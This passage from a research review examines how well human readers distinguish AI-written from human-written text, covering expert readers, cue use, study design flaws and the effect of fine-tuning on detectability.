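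The 0.36 is how well several cues together predict whether someone is lying, and the 0.63 is how well such cues predict the verdict. The 0.93 is how closely the two sets of predictions match, and it would be 1 if judges weighted the cues exactly as they should. Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other three numbers, assuming that whatever the cues failed to predict about lies was unrelated to whatever they failed to predict about verdicts. Under a less favourable assumption, based on studies of other kinds of judgement, it falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high. They concluded that people fail to detect lies mainly because the cues to lying are weak, and that this is why training in the right cues helps so little.

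The published regressions allow a rough version of the same calculation for AI-written profiles. The 15 features predict the source with a correlation of about 0.3, so the evidence is about as weak as it is for lies. But the cues readers rely on match the cues that predict the source much less closely. If the features are treated as unrelated, the two columns of odds ratios give a match of about 0.1, compared with 0.93 for lies. The features do overlap, so the exact figure means little, but the gap is large. Readers of AI-written text seem to have had both weak evidence and a poor match, while judges of lies have mostly had only weak evidence.

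Experience could explain the difference. Hartwig and Bond suggest that people may learn the truth about enough lies in everyday life to develop sound intuitions. Hardly any of the readers in these experiments can have had similar practice with language models. If experience is the reason, readers' use of cues should be easier to correct for AI text than for lies, as the Czech readers' progress with feedback also suggests. Correction would help only where the text contains cues that distinguish it from human writing.

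### Would an "AI accent" help?

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that education will do much, partly because future models may make any lesson out of date. They propose instead that developers give AI systems an "accent", a recognisable way of writing that lets readers identify AI text without a label. People tend to ignore labels, and nobody wants one on every autocorrected message. In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock compares the idea to recognising a regional American accent, and suggests combining it with watermarking, a hidden statistical signal that software can detect.

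The team would have AI avoid language that readers wrongly associate with people, such as informal and colloquial speech, but current systems use it. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish experiment in which judges questioned an AI and a person. Sixteen participants treated colloquial language as proof of a human, and in most of those cases the AI had produced it. Giving AI an accent based on what readers already suspect would also cause some human writers to be mistaken for AI. Readers associated grammatical errors and long words with machines, but real hosts, daters and freelancers produced more of both than the AI did.

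The main difficulty is that an accent only works if the AI's users want to keep it. Someone who has AI write a dating profile usually wants it to sound like them, and a fraudster needs it to. Removing the accent would take no more than fine-tuning a model on ordinary profiles, which Jakesch's team did. If most AI text carried an accent, readers would learn to rely on it, and the fraudster's accent-free text would seem more human than it does now.

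## Does misjudgement depend on the reader, the text and the model?

Some readers have already learned to recognise AI-written text by features that nobody designed. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired nine freelancers to judge whether newspaper and magazine articles were AI-written. Four of them did about as badly as the readers of the profiles. The other five, who often used chatbots to write or edit, were correct about 95% of the time on the same articles, without training or feedback.

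### Nine readers and 300 articles

The team took 150 articles, each under about 1,000 words, from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. It gave the headline, subtitle and approximate length of each to an AI model, which wrote its own version. The models were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Readers saw the articles one at a time, in batches of 60, half of them AI-written. They judged whether each article was AI-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their reasons.

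All nine people read the first batch, in which the AI articles came from GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never wrote with AI had a hit rate of 56.7% and a false alarm rate of about 52%, so their accuracy was about 52%. The five who often wrote with AI had a hit rate of 92.7% and a false alarm rate of about 4%. (The paper's text and table give slightly different false alarm rates.) d′ was roughly 0.1 for the first group and more than 3 for the second. Both groups felt confident, with average ratings of 4.0 and 4.4.

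Only the five experienced readers went on to the other four batches. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, and it remained accurate even when the team had the AI articles rewritten to hide their origin.

The way the team chose these five readers limits what the result means. At first it tested five people, and one of them, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The team then recruited ten more freelancers with a similar background, all professional editors or writers who used AI heavily. Each began with five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five of the ten passed this test and went on to the full first batch of 60 articles. Four of them got at least 54 right and joined the study. The experiment shows that very good readers exist, but not how common they are among heavy users, or whether using chatbots made them good.

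The 92.7% also comes from the batch that the team used to select the readers, so it slightly overstates their accuracy. The later batches are a fairer test. The readers' individual results in those batches average a hit rate of about 86% and a false alarm rate of about 6%, or roughly 90% accuracy, which is still far better than any result in the profile experiments.

Working with words doesn't seem to be enough to make someone good at recognising AI text. Three of the four inexperienced readers also wrote, edited or taught English for a living. The fourth used chatbots daily, but not for writing. This is weak evidence because there were so few people, but it fits the idea that the skill comes from reading a lot of AI prose closely.

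### Overused words and familiar endings

The inexperienced readers took any "fancy" or rare word as a sign of AI, and they believed that people write more grammatically than machines do. The profile readers had made both mistakes. The inexperienced readers also attributed neutral prose to AI, which leads to errors with news articles because journalists are supposed to sound neutral.

The experienced readers knew which words chatbots of the time overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". They also noticed stock constructions such as "not only … but also", examples that always came in threes, and vaguely optimistic endings. They knew that people make more grammatical errors than AI does. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%.

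How well a cue identifies AI text can depend on how narrowly a reader defines it. Rare words in general are a poor sign of AI, but a short list of particular words was a good one in 2024. But when the experienced readers mistook human writing for AI text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "crucial" or "delve".

The five did not all rely on the same signs. One noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another considered whether quotations sounded like real speech. Pooling their knowledge, which a teacher marking essays alone cannot do, helps explain why the majority vote beat most of the individuals, whose hit rates over all five batches ranged from 59% to 97%.

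The 59% figure is for a copyeditor who caught 93% of the AI articles in the third batch. The copyeditor caught only 16.7% in the fourth batch, the first written by o1-pro, and none in the last. The o1-pro articles contained contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", which the copyeditor took as signs of a human writer. Informality had misled the profile readers in the same way. The copyeditor had hardly mentioned informality in earlier batches, so the assumption probably did no harm until a model wrote less formally.

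### Do people who know AI well read it well?

Knowing a lot about language models does not guarantee that a reader can recognise their writing. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 people with training in computing or statistics, most of whom had submitted or reviewed machine-learning papers. All had used language models, and 71% called their knowledge of them good or in-depth. They were confident in their judgements but could not reliably distinguish the original abstracts of machine-learning papers from versions written or edited by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. However, the team asked only about half of them to guess and told the rest who had written what, so the study could have missed a modest ability. Abstracts are also short and follow a fixed pattern, which leaves little room for a model's usual style to show.

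Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, got a very different result with readers of a similar background. Their 19 readers, all students or researchers in language processing, averaged 87.6% over 16 collections of text in nine languages. They mostly had to pick the human text from a pair. By the formulas used earlier for the Czech readers, their score corresponds to about 79% on single texts, still well above chance. All had worked with AI-written text before, and the undergraduates among them had spent a year or two researching how to detect it. Each read texts in their native language.

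Ordinary chatbot use may also be easy to spot when nobody tries to hide it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters were quite successful at identifying answers that survey respondents had taken from a language model. According to the paper, the raters succeeded because respondents didn't use evasive tactics, and this success will probably last only "for the moment".

### A null result with hardly any human texts

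Loth and colleagues concluded that people cannot tell AI-written text from human-written text, the most pessimistic conclusion of the recent studies. They collected 2,318 judgements of short news texts, most of them written by six models ranging from GPT-4o down to open models with 7 billion parameters. Readers rated each text from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). The average ratings for AI-written and human-written texts differed by only 4% of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.04), and no model's ratings stood out from the others'.

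The published numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports 1,054 participants, each of whom judged between 5 and 87 texts, with a median of 12. Even at five texts each, they would have made 5,270 judgements, more than twice the reported total. That total implies an average of 2.2 judgements per participant. The statistical test comparing the six models also implies about 2,355 judgements of AI-written texts alone, more than the whole dataset. Perhaps the 1,054 includes people who signed up and then judged little or nothing, but that would not explain the number implied by the statistical test.

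The design is a bigger problem, because about 98% of the texts were AI-written. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human texts, and the margin of error on d is about 0.3. The study could then have missed a real ability to tell human and AI texts apart, equivalent to about 57% accuracy on an even mix.

The same imbalance undermines the finding that people familiar with fake news were more accurate (r = 0.35). When nearly every text is AI-written, anyone who tends to answer "machine" will score well, so these people may only have been more suspicious.

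*TURING* gives a better estimate for ordinary readers. Its 214 participants judged 500 texts, half of them human-written, in ten genres and were correct about 59% of the time. Accuracy varied with the genre and the model.

### Chat messages, encyclopaedia articles and poems

People can sometimes recognise AI from very little text. Laubrock briefly reports an experiment with German chat messages, cut to their first 25 words. Students wrote some of the messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released in 2026, wrote the others on the same topics. For some of these, the models received a student's other messages to imitate, then revised their messages after students pointed out what still sounded like AI.

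Readers achieved an AUC ("area under the curve") of .82, which means they had an 82% chance of finding a randomly chosen AI message more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a reader who is not biased towards either answer, .82 corresponds to about 74% accuracy on single messages. That is far above the result for the profiles, most of which were longer. But Rosin and Laubrock have not yet published the experiment, so nobody outside the team can check its design. If they averaged several people's ratings of each message before calculating the AUC, a single reader would score below .82.

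Genre affects accuracy even among specialists. In Wang and colleagues' study, accuracy in Vietnamese was 80% on news but 51% on Wikipedia articles. They suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because it is so common in their training data. The one person who judged Arabic tweets scored 50%, while accuracy on Arabic news was at least 93%. Some of that difference arises because the news came in pairs and the tweets did not.

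Köbis and Mossink (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested people on poems by GPT-2. According to Akpinar and colleagues, readers could recognise the GPT-2 poems when they were drawn at random, but not when people had picked out the best ones. The GPT-2 news stories also benefited from being hand-picked.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used a later model. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was written by AI or a human 46.6% of the time, a figure that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites as evidence that the problem extends beyond prose. Readers also rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Accuracy below 50% suggests that they noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They may have assumed that a human wrote the more pleasing poem,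 much as the Czech readers at first assumed that a human wrote the more readable text.

### The same model with and without fine-tuning

Unlike today's chatbots, the models that wrote the profiles had not gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and tends to give it a recognisable style. Jakesch's team had also fine-tuned them to imitate real profiles, including the way people write about family. A chatbot given only a prompt for a dating profile is more likely to write in its usual style, which readers can learn to recognise.

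Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, came closest to testing this explanation directly. They had GPT-4o write tweets on eleven contentious topics, such as abortion and Brexit, both in its ordinary form and after fine-tuning on 2,000 unrelated tweets. In two parallel studies with 250 Mechanical Turk workers in all, readers were right 61% of the time when the AI tweets came from the ordinary model and 54% when they came from the fine-tuned one. Each figure is based on more than 3,000 judgements, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning each model in the study took at most three hours and cost at most $26.

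The team also measured how tweets from the two versions differed from human ones. Each number below is the probability that a random AI tweet has more of the feature than a random human tweet, minus the probability that it has less. Zero means the feature is uninformative.

| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
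| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |

The profile readers took first-person pronouns and contractions as signs of a person. Relying on either would have misled them with ordinary GPT-4o, whose tweets contained more of both than human tweets did. After fine-tuning, neither feature helped distinguish AI tweets from human ones. Hashtags were more common in the ordinary model's tweets than in human tweets but less common in the fine-tuned model's, so a reader who had learned to associate them with AI would have done worse than chance by relying on them after fine-tuning.

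These numbers also suggest that readers misjudge the two versions for different reasons. Someone comparing an ordinary GPT-4o tweet with a human one could have picked out the AI tweet about 96% of the time by counting emojis alone. If the tweets in the reading test were typical, people who scored 61% were ignoring very strong evidence. The fine-tuned model's tweets contained much less evidence that they were AI-written.

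Other comparisons mostly agree. Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) studied replies to hate speech by Llama 2, an older Meta model, in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*. Two research assistants easily recognised the replies that the model wrote from instructions, but had more trouble recognising those it wrote after being fine-tuned on human replies. In Wang and colleagues' study, one Italian reader identified every GPT-4o news article but only 88% of those by a far smaller model fine-tuned for Italian.

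Fine-tuning does not always make a model's text harder to detect, though. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used a trained classifier instead of human readers. Models without instruction tuning were generally the hardest to detect, and fine-tuning made some of them easier to detect. Fine-tuning was most effective at reducing detection for models that had been made into assistants. This fits the idea that most AI text is recognisable by its assistant-like manner.

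Nobody seems to have asked readers as good as Russell's five to identify text by a fine-tuned model. The nearest evidence comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They showed 28 graduates of top creative writing programmes pairs of passages in the style of a famous author, one by AI and one by a trained writer. The graduates judged which was better written, and did not have to say who wrote it. They chose the AI passage in roughly a quarter of pairs when the AI had only instructions and examples, and in 58% when the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Pangram, a commercial detection program, flagged 97% of the AI passages written without fine-tuning and 3% of those written with it. If the graduates relied on the same signs of AI writing as the program, fine-tuning removed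 the signs their training had taught them to notice.

Without such fine-tuning, text from current models still contains plenty of evidence that AI wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the latest AI models could tell who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so each company's models must have a distinctive style. The reasons the models gave matched traits that earlier research had found in AI writing, which suggests that an attentive person could notice at least some of them. But the texts averaged about 750 words, roughly ten times the length of a dating profile.

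There is little evidence on self-presentations written by current models. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes one study, by Karakash and colleagues, in which eight spine surgeons and trainees could not tell AI-written personal statements from those of real applicants. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the profile experiments with a recent model, so it is unknown whether dating profiles from an ordinary chatbot would fool readers as often as those from the fine-tuned GPT-3 did.
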